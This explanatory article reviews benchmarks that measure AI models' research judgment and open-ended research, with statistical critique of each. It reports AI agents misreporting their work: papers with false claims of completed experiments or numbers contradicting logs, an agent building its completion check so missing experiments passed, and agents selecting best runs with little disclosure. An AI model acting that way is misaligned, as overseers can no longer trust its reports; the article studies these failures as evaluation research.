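A "Tuned" submission follows a known recipe with adjusted settings, such as a standard quality filter with a new threshold on the multilingual text-selection task. A "Composed" submission combines published methods in a new way, such as one paper's filter with another's rule for balancing languages. A "Modified" submission changes the structure of at least one method, and an "Invented" submission has at least one structural component with no precedent in the literature.

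None of the 540 submissions counted as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then labelled about 1,600 experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, in case the models had proposed something original and dropped it. They found nothing original there either.

The mix of the other classes did change. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5x were Tuned, while most from runs above it were Composed. Modified submissions were rare until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model. Better-scoring runs thus tended to recombine more boldly, though the labels can't show that this caused the better scores.

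How much weight the zero deserves depends on the labeller, Fable 5.0. It evidently didn't call an old idea new by overlooking an obscure precedent. It's harder to rule out that it called a new idea old, because a labeller with a loose definition of precedent could find one for almost anything.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Their official submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With about two dozen human runs, 8% is roughly two submissions. So the absence of inventions doesn't put the models behind the experts. It may have more to do with which approaches work best within 40 GPU hours on a well-defined problem. Jaffe and Sherburn describe progress so far as shallow and moderate optimisation and warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

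### Hiding the score

The newsletter writer thezvi remarks in *AI #189* that AI systems are good at whatever type of research taste people can measure. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks to see how much their results depend on the visible validation score. In these, the Researcher learns that a hidden score exists but not how it is calculated, and gets no validation set or scores, so it has to work out for itself what counts as progress.

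Two models attempted each task six times. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 on the normal versions of the four tasks to 0.54 on the messy versions, keeping 49% of its value, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, keeping 40%. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the interval for Opus 5.0 runs from 19% to 104% of its normal value. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts they are compared with could see their own validation scores. Experts without those scores would presumably have done worse too, so the messy multipliers are best read as lower bounds.

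Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with a visible score and about 9.5 times as efficient without one, a difference well within the noise. If hiding the score halves a model's efficiency, it sets the model back by about one doubling, or three months at the recent rate. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to think that the improvement depends on a visible score.

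Both models built a substitute test in almost every messy run. Opus 5.0 often assembled its test from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

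## Do newer models choose better when they only have to judge?

A full *TasteVal* run takes about two days on an expensive chip. A much cheaper test is to show a model a decision that somebody has already faced and grade its answer. The model might have to pick the better of two proposals or predict an experiment's score, but it doesn't carry out the research itself.

Researchers described at least eight such tests between December 2025 and November 2026. To decide which answers are right, some tests use experts' preferences, some use what the field later published, and some use what happened when somebody tried the idea. Most compare only current models, but three cover enough releases to show a trend. Newer models did better in two of these, and the third is too small to show whether they did.

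### The next step in a session that went wrong

The best series of results across one developer's models comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used its coding agent, Claude Code, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Mythos Preview, saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

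Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of 8 or 9 points either way from sampling error alone. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the 13-point gain would run from about 1 to 25 points. The gain is probably more certain than that because both models faced the same moments. Mythos Preview is probably better at this than Opus 4.5, but it's hard to say by how much.

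The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, which made it easier to beat. If you collected one researcher's worst decisions and asked an equally good researcher what to do instead, the second would usually look better. Anthropic acknowledges this, and uses the researcher's choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The selection distorts that comparison much less, because every model has the same weak decision to beat.

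As a check on the judge, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This rules out the crudest kind of bias, since a judge that simply favored Claude's suggestions, perhaps because they were better written, would have preferred them here too.

The control moments also show how much the headline figure depends on which decisions go into the test. Suppose that a share p of all decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second, ignoring the many ordinary decisions in between. A model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second has an overall win rate of

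0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This reaches 50% only when p is about 0.68, so such a model would match the researchers only if more than two thirds of their decisions were wrong.

Anthropic gives one figure for the control moments rather than one per model, which weakens the evidence for a trend. A newer model could do better on the first set just by suggesting unusual ideas more often, since the researcher's own idea had failed every time. The same tendency would make it do worse on the control moments. If Mythos Preview did at least as well there as Opus 4.5, the case for better judgment would be much stronger.

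Hindsight probably also distorts both figures. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared untested suggestions with steps whose outcomes were already known. In the first set those steps had failed, and at the control moments they had worked, so the 64% is probably too high and the 20% too low.

### Forks with a recorded outcome

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by using decisions from finished runs by AI agents. Its test, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. Each question shows a run only up to a decision point and describes two directions the agent could take next.

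In 172 of the questions, two attempts at the same task took different directions from the same point, and one succeeded while the other failed, so both directions have a real outcome. The other 330 questions come from single runs in which an agent tried one direction, hit a failure, and finished the task another way. These are closer to Anthropic's test, though here the agent did follow the better direction to completion.

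An attempt can also fail because of bad luck or poor coding after the fork. To limit the effect of such failures on the labels, Pan and colleagues showed the full record to several judge models and kept a question only if all of them agreed with its label. They also dropped any question that every judge could answer from the wording of the two options alone. About 11% of the candidate questions remained. Two human reviewers then checked a sample of 100. After seeing the outcomes, they made 172 clear judgments, 170 of which matched the labels.

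Each model answers every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and has to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first of 14 models with 59.7%, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. The test compares contemporary models from several developers, but it includes this one step between generations, which brought practically no improvement.

The models averaged 62.3% when a fact that settled the matter was already visible before the fork, but 21.0%, slightly below guessing, when the evidence appeared only after more work. Longer reasoning made little difference. Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by −0.2 points and that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by +2.2. Even an excellent researcher may be unable to predict the right choice at some of the hardest forks, so 100% is probably not a realistic target.

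Pan and colleagues also checked whether Taste-Bench was just another measure of coding ability. For 11 of the models, they found a correlation of 0.63 between scores on Taste-Bench and scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Coding ability would therefore account for about 40% of the variance in Taste-Bench scores. But with only 11 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.89, so the two abilities could be almost unrelated or almost the same.

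A developer could also raise its next model's score by training for it. When Pan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on some of the engineering questions, its score on questions from other tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. The trained model's advice also helped a separate agent, which completed 14.6% of 41 held-out software tasks by itself and 33.7% with the advice. With advice that was always correct, it completed 39.0%. These conditions were favourable because the advice covered forks that Pan and colleagues had already found in earlier runs on the same tasks. An agent on a new task would first have to notice that it had reached a fork.

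### Agreement with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues grade the models against expert opinion, because nobody has carried out the proposals. They had Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

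Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest comparisons. For each pair, a single researcher had to feel strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which is roughly the highest agreement one could expect from a model.

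The 19 models tested came out between October 2025 and the summer of 2026 and scored from about 41% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best on general tests of agents. Opus 5 is also newer than Fable 5, so the latest models did not score highest on this test.

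With so few pairs, however, the test can hardly tell one model from another. The standard error of a score p on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/92) ≈ 0.052

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points, so any score from 40% to 60% is compatible with guessing. The margin for the difference between two models would be √2 times as large, or about 14 points, if they judged separate pairs. It is somewhat smaller because they judge the same pairs. For example, it is about 11 points if exactly one model is right on 30% of them. However, the same proposals appear in several pairs, which increases the margin.

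The 19-point gap between the best score (60%) and the worst (41%) could be entirely due to chance. If 19 models all guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about that much. The same gap would be convincing if the two models had been chosen in advance, but these two were picked because they had the highest and lowest of 19 scores.

Detecting a five-point difference between two models would take about 770 pairs, more than eight times as many. Even a real improvement of ten points a year would be hard to detect in *TASTE*, since its models span less than a year. Although it tests a series of models, it provides almost no evidence about whether they are getting better or worse.

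Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats. But both gains come from the same 92 pairs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported, with a margin of error of about 13 points. But the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the models had not. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement across all confidence levels was only 53%.

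The models made some of their errors because they focused on how well a proposal answered its original question, although the instructions told them not to. They did this mostly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, while guessing would get about 9. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or only about three pairs. A new model could therefore improve its score noticeably by following this one instruction better, without any change in its research judgment.

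### What the field did next

Later papers can supply far more answers than ten researchers can. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, December 2025), an early test of this kind, had models rank finished papers. Jaffe and Sherburn class it as retrospective because the research was already complete. Recognizing a good finished paper is presumably easier than deciding whether to start the project.

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, instead let the model consult only papers from before a cutoff date, usually 30 September or 31 December 2025, and mark its answers against what came out afterwards. Their 500 tasks cover four areas of AI, including language-model agents and image generation. In some, the model picks which of several research directions will gain momentum. In others, it identifies the bottleneck holding an area back, ranks projects for a team, or chooses the right conference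 for a piece of work.

Tian and colleagues tested four models, each from a different developer. Without any papers or tools, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did almost equally well, scoring 0.634 and 0.619 out of 1 for agreement with later developments. Turning the models into research agents made their evidence easier to trace but improved their foresight only modestly. The agents often cited relevant papers but drew the wrong predictions from them. The study included only one model per developer, so it doesn't compare one generation with the next.

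*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has models write proposals instead of choosing from a list. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only papers from before 2026. A judge model then checked how much of each 2026 paper in the same field had a counterpart among the proposals, comparing problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Human papers seldom match each other closely either, so *IdeaTaste* reports results relative to how well the 2026 papers match one another. On average the models reached 18% of this human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

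Surprisingly, the older models did better. The two models trained before 2026, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, reached about 26% of the human level for ideas. The four newer models reached about 14%, even though they may have seen some of the 2026 papers during training. Taken at face value, this would mean that newer models have worse judgment.

Zhong and colleagues also had 11 experienced reviewers rate a sample of the proposals and papers without being told which was which. The table shows their ratings beside the matching scores, which are averaged over the four fields and come from the version of the test in which agents could read each other's earlier proposals.

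| Model | Released | Ideas matched (human level = 100%) | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 34% | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 20% | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 21% | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | July 2026 | 11% | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 16% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 13% | 42.5 |
| *Human papers* | *2026* | *100%* | *49.5* |

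The two measures rank the models in almost exactly opposite orders. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas but got the lowest rating from reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest and got the highest. The newer models generally got higher ratings.

One possible explanation is that vague proposals are easier to match. Most matches were on the problem and the motivation, and very few were on the approach or the plan. A proposal that describes a popular problem in general terms could match more papers than a specific one would. Zhong and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it's right, a model could lose points by becoming more precise.

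Scoring proposals by whether they match the literature also penalises originality, because a good idea that nobody else had gets no credit. This doesn't seem to explain much of the models' poor results, since reviewers gave proposals without a human counterpart an average of 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that had one.

The ratings are not conclusive either. Each model's figure comes from 16 proposals with two reviews each. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers. If they marked down work they thought was AI-generated, the proposals' ratings are too low. Experts can also misjudge how an idea will turn out. Kanke cites earlier work in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried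 out the ideas.

The six models differ in size and developer as well as age, so *IdeaTaste* can't isolate the effect of model generation. A long series based on later literature would also be awkward to maintain, because the cutoff has to move forward as newer models are trained on more recent papers, and someone has to rerun the old models each time for a fair comparison.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

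An experiment's result doesn't depend on fashion or a reviewer's opinion, and a researcher who can predict it reliably can skip the experiment and save computing time for those with uncertain results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the ability to predict results separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 *TasteVal* runs on four of their tasks. Each model read the task, the run's earlier experiments and their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted its validation score.

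The size of an error means little without some idea of how much scores usually move, so Jaffe and Sherburn scale it:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

Suppose the first three experiments in a run scored 3.10, 3.00 and 3.04 (invented numbers). The score changed by 0.10 and then 0.04, an average of 0.07. A prediction that misses the next score by 0.035, half that average, has a scaled error of 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few wild guesses can't dominate the average error.

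Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. No predictor can reach zero error, because the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time it is run. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated from the results that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211.

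The error on this test does fall with newer models, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. It is now about 0.41, halfway between the error of the last-score guess and the noise floor. If the fitted curve continued, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The noise floor leaves out variation in how the Coder implements a description, so the lowest achievable error is probably above this floor, and models may be closer to it than these figures suggest.

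The improvement is much more gradual than the recent rise in the compute multiplier, but the two don't necessarily conflict. An error that can't fall below 0.211 has much less room to change than a ratio with no upper limit, and a slightly better prediction might save many hours if it rules out a long experiment. Most of the recent gain in compute efficiency may also have come from something other than prediction, such as having better ideas to try.

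### Choosing among their own ideas

The models in this prediction test judged experiments that someone else had chosen. In *rTaste*, Kanke has models propose their own, starting from seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposes five small experiments, working once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. It sets a numerical threshold for each experiment, gives the probability that the result will pass it, and ranks the five by how worthwhile they are to pursue.

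Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. This is the most valuable part of the design, because researchers normally run only their favourites and so can't tell whether their ranking was any good.

Before the experiments ran, two language models searched the literature to judge whether each experiment was new. Three auditor models later judged how sound and valuable each one was. By these judgments, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new, including about three in five of those from the four larger models and one in five of those from the two smaller models. Most of the ideas were modest, and only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that language-model reviewers considered non-obvious. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or as a team.

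The models were less good at picking the best of their own proposals. Their first choice was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking whichever experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The model's choice scored 3 percentage points higher than that rule, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. The two methods picked the same experiment in 47% of cases, and the one written first was usually an obvious follow-up to the paper.

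The interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage, so the models' rankings could still be useful. But *rTaste* shows that beating a random pick is too weak a test of judgment, because a model that thinks of its better ideas first will pass just by ranking them in the order it wrote them. Anthropic's and Pan's tests avoid this problem because their options don't come from the model's own list.

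The results for the forecasts are similar. Kanke measures forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments passed for the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so the agent's extra reading and literature searches made no measurable difference.

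How often a model's experiments "succeed" also depends on where it sets the threshold. Four sets of proposals for one paper included much the same experiment, and reviewers thought that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the experiments had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In sound experiments, the two GPT models passed 25% of their tests and the two Claude models passed 52%. If a future version of *rTaste* reports rising pass rates, easier thresholds might therefore be the cause.

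Language models supplied all the quality labels, and two of the three auditors were among the models tested. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of its rank, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. Kanke suggests they might reason more carefully if the ranking decided which experiments ran.

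## Do newer models do better on whole open-ended research projects?

In the tests described so far, the model had either a score to raise or a single decision to make. In a whole project, it gets a question and must write a paper. It has to decide which experiments would answer the question, run them, notice when an approach isn't working, and describe the results accurately. Each decision depends on earlier ones, so a model that chooses well between two options can still waste a week on a whole project.

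Whole research projects can be graded by submitting the resulting papers to a conference. For example, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptances are a poor way to compare model generations. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that papers are easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. The AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

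Three studies from 2026 use graders or grading criteria from the field being researched. Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two research questions, too few to show a trend. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several model generations on the same 15 projects. In both studies, people chose the questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) had 19 models choose their own questions, but the models only wrote proposals.

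### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote the paper then review the agent's version as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the same question, so they can tell whether the agent made progress.

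Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked for six days on each of two research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a tabular model, which makes predictions from tables, has changed in character. Opus 4.8 had $3,000 for model fees, a separate budget for GPUs, its own Linux machine and full access to the web. It could delegate work to copies of itself, and one copy reviewed drafts against the conference's criteria after reading only the finished PDF.

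The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The engineering also went well, and the agent fixed nearly every technical fault by itself. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted it would get stuck in a loop of errors.

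The agent's problems began when its first hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the tabular project, it tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, relying on small experiments with artificially altered data. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the rest of the time on a paper defending this conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

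The agent responded to criticism mostly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewing copy of the agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent still never started over with a different approach, even though both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. The setup may have contributed, since it required a paper and didn't let the agent report failure.

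Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different scaffold. Sol did better than Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed. But its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and its paper made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 budget too fast, using it up in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with nearly 100 hours left. Opus 4.8 had managed its budget badly too, by spending too little.

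Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. If the success rate is p, the chance of two failures is (1 − p)², which falls below 5% only when p is above about 78%. Sol's run adds little evidence, because Sol worked on one of the same questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

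Case studies like these are better at showing how a project fails. Here the logs show good first ideas and competent engineering, but poor decisions in between. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself. So that others can check this reading, they have released their reviews and logs, except for the detailed logs of the project whose paper isn't public yet.

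In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they plan to repeat the evaluations regularly, next with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. It will be hard to keep the evaluations consistent over time. The personas paper is already public, so later models will need new questions, and a model could seem better only because its question was easier.

### Fifteen problems set by scientists

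Lee and colleagues' study is much better suited to comparing model generations. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, and asked them for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. In one, the agent has to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems, including this one, have no single score to raise, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

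Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description that included all the conditions for success. There was no time limit. Lee and colleagues restarted any agent that stopped early, up to five times, until it judged its work complete. All the Claude models ran in one scaffold and both GPT models in another, so comparisons between models from the same company are fairly well controlled.

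The scientists' conditions became a checklist with three parts. The first covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The second covers whether all the required files are there, and the third covers whether the work meets the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

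None of the 135 papers passed the whole checklist, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows the six Claude and GPT models. The study's three open-weight models produced no clean papers, meaning papers that passed every integrity item.

| Model | Clean papers (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers with false claims of completed work | Papers missing a scientific target |
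|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 9 | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 11 | 9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 2 | 9 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 1 | 9 |

The complete failure on the full checklist overstates how badly the models did, because a paper had to pass every item and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. No human scientist attempted the problems under the same rules, so it's unknown how many people would have passed. At a slightly lower bar of 90% of the items on the scientist's standard, Opus 5.5 and Sol each passed on three papers and Astra on four, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never passed.

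The count of clean papers is also a misleading measure of progress, because it is all or nothing. There are about 18 integrity items per paper. If a model passed each one independently with probability q, its chance of a clean paper would be

q¹⁸

The chance of a clean paper is 15% when q is 0.90 and 70% when q is 0.98. A modest gain in q therefore adds many clean papers when q is already high, while even a large gain adds hardly any when q is low. The formula is only a rough guide because real failures tend to cluster in the same papers, but it helps explain why Astra has nearly twice as many clean papers as Sol despite scoring only nine points higher on the items. With 15 papers each, the gap of 11 to 6 could also be luck. If papers are independent trials, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

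### Newer models describe their work more accurately

The clearest improvement is in how well the papers match the work behind them. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 14 of Opus 5's papers and five of Opus 5.5's. Among the GPT models, this happened in three of Sol's papers and none of Astra's. Mismatches between the paper and the code fell from 12 to five for the Opus models and from five to none for the GPT models.

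Nearly all of the improvement in the Opus line came with Opus 5.5. Opus 5 did slightly worse on integrity than Opus 4.8, although it did better on the rest of the checklist.

Most of these failures don't involve invented results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the released gradings. Typical cases included a paper that reports ten random seeds when the agent ran nine, or 400 training epochs when the logs show 320. They also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 53 that lacked support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, one paper reported a baseline's result as the new method's.

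Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented results to make its papers look better, yet the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of Lee's problems. The findings may differ because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while Lee's checklist also catches careless reporting.

Better reporting is a gain, but it's only loosely connected to research judgment, because an agent can accurately describe a pointless experiment. The connection is closest when an agent bases a conclusion on the wrong number, because an agent that mistakes the baseline's result for its own has misread what its experiment shows.

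### GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers

Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring model, which is a problem because it may have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues chose it as the judge because it graded more consistently than Opus 5.5, but consistent grades can still be biased. Astra gave 87% of a sample of papers the same overall grade four times in a row, compared with 58% for Opus 5.5.

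To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, twice as many as Astra had. It was more lenient than Astra towards every agent, especially the Claude models, though the differences between developers were small enough to be due to chance. Like Astra, Opus 5.5 found the fewest faults in the GPT models' papers, so Astra's preference for its own family can't fully explain their lead. The choice of judge greatly affects how many papers count as clean, but it appears to affect the ranking of developers much less.

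Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that checks the numbers in a paper without using a language model. It searches the agent's result files for each number and certifies the number if its label in the files fits the words around it in the paper. It also tries nearby wrong values to make sure the match isn't a coincidence. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates they checked. The program misses about two thirds of the numbers that people can trace, so its figures are lower limits.

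It certified 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers and 76% in Astra's, although it could process only seven of Sol's papers and four of Astra's. The figures were 8% for Opus 4.8, 12% for Opus 5 and 14% for Opus 5.5, which show almost none of the large improvement that the judge found in Opus 5.5.

One explanation is that the judge checks only two or three groups of numbers per paper, probably the most prominent ones. Opus 5.5 may report its headline results correctly and still be careless with the others. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found some that a person could trace and others that the model had apparently worked out while writing and never saved. They call the explanation a hypothesis, and 14 numbers are too few to confirm it or rule it out. Until someone checks more of the uncertified numbers by hand, the improvement between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5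 is less certain than the one in the main table.

The judge was also better at finding specific faults than at assessing scientific value. Ten scientists reviewed and compared 45 papers on their own problems, three per problem, without knowing which model had written each one. The checklist covered 94% of the major weaknesses they named, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. The checklist covered 75% of their criticisms about the quality and importance of the science, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a checklist item.

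### Missed targets and early stopping

The last column of the table hardly changes. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Astra each missed a scientific target on nine of the 15 problems, and Sol missed one on six. A target might be to match an existing method's accuracy with half the training data. Newer models are better at reporting what they did, but by this count they don't meet the targets more often.

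The count could hide some progress. It doesn't show how narrowly a model missed, or whether all the models missed on the same problems. If they did, some targets may be impossible to meet, since nobody had tried these follow-ups before. A model that misses can also still do good science by honestly reporting that its idea failed.

Analysis and explanation have improved slowly. The number of papers in which either was inadequate fell from 13 for Opus 4.8 to 11 for Opus 5 and 10 for Opus 5.5. It was 10 for Sol and eight for Astra. Originality and use of the literature improved more, with failures falling from 10 papers to five and then four across the three Opus models.

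To find out why the projects fell short, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed all 41 scheduled runs as complete. No later review caught the four missing experiments.

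In 34 of the runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. On a materials problem, Sol's new method did better than the old one on one split of the data but worse on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol acknowledged that the method also missed the efficiency target and did worse on all three additional materials, and it based the paper on those results. Opus 4.8 had ended its tabular project in much the same way.

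It is unclear whether this fault is shrinking, because Lee and colleagues don't break the 64 runs down by model. The runs come from a pool of 105, the number seven agents would produce on 15 problems, so Astra and Opus 5.5 may be missing or underrepresented.

With no deadline, Astra's median run lasted only 1.3 hours, compared with 2.9 for Sol and 5.3 for Opus 5.5. Astra stopped when it could have kept working on the targets it missed, but more time might not have helped. Among runs by the same model, longer ones scored no better, and the slowest models were among the weakest. The agents seem to lack a good reason to start again, rather than the time to do so.

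Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe *InnovationEval*, an October 2026 evaluation by Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch removed the kind of selection the task didn't allow. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a less harmful version of this weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

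### Letting the model choose the question

Hall and Myers tested problem selection in political science, Hall's own field. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was one of Hall's advisers. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave each model summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples and had it write 15 proposals. Across all the models, more than 260 proposals were usable.

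PhD candidates and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a published Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody knew the answers yet, which study would teach us more about something important.

The older models did badly on design. GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. It typically lost because it compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, and such states differ in many other ways. From January 2026, nearly all new models won more often than they lost. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides whom a policy affects. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports a 93% win rate for OpenAI's Astra 6.2. Anthropic's newest models also beat Snyder's papers, but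 by a smaller margin.

The timing is close to the December 2025 break in Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier. It's suggestive that two such different tests of design improved at about the same time.

A win rate of 93% doesn't mean Astra 6.2 is a better researcher than Snyder. Many of his papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of design have risen since. Snyder's designs also had to work with real data, while nobody carried out the models' studies. A natural experiment can look convincing in a proposal and then turn out to be impossible because the records it needs don't exist.

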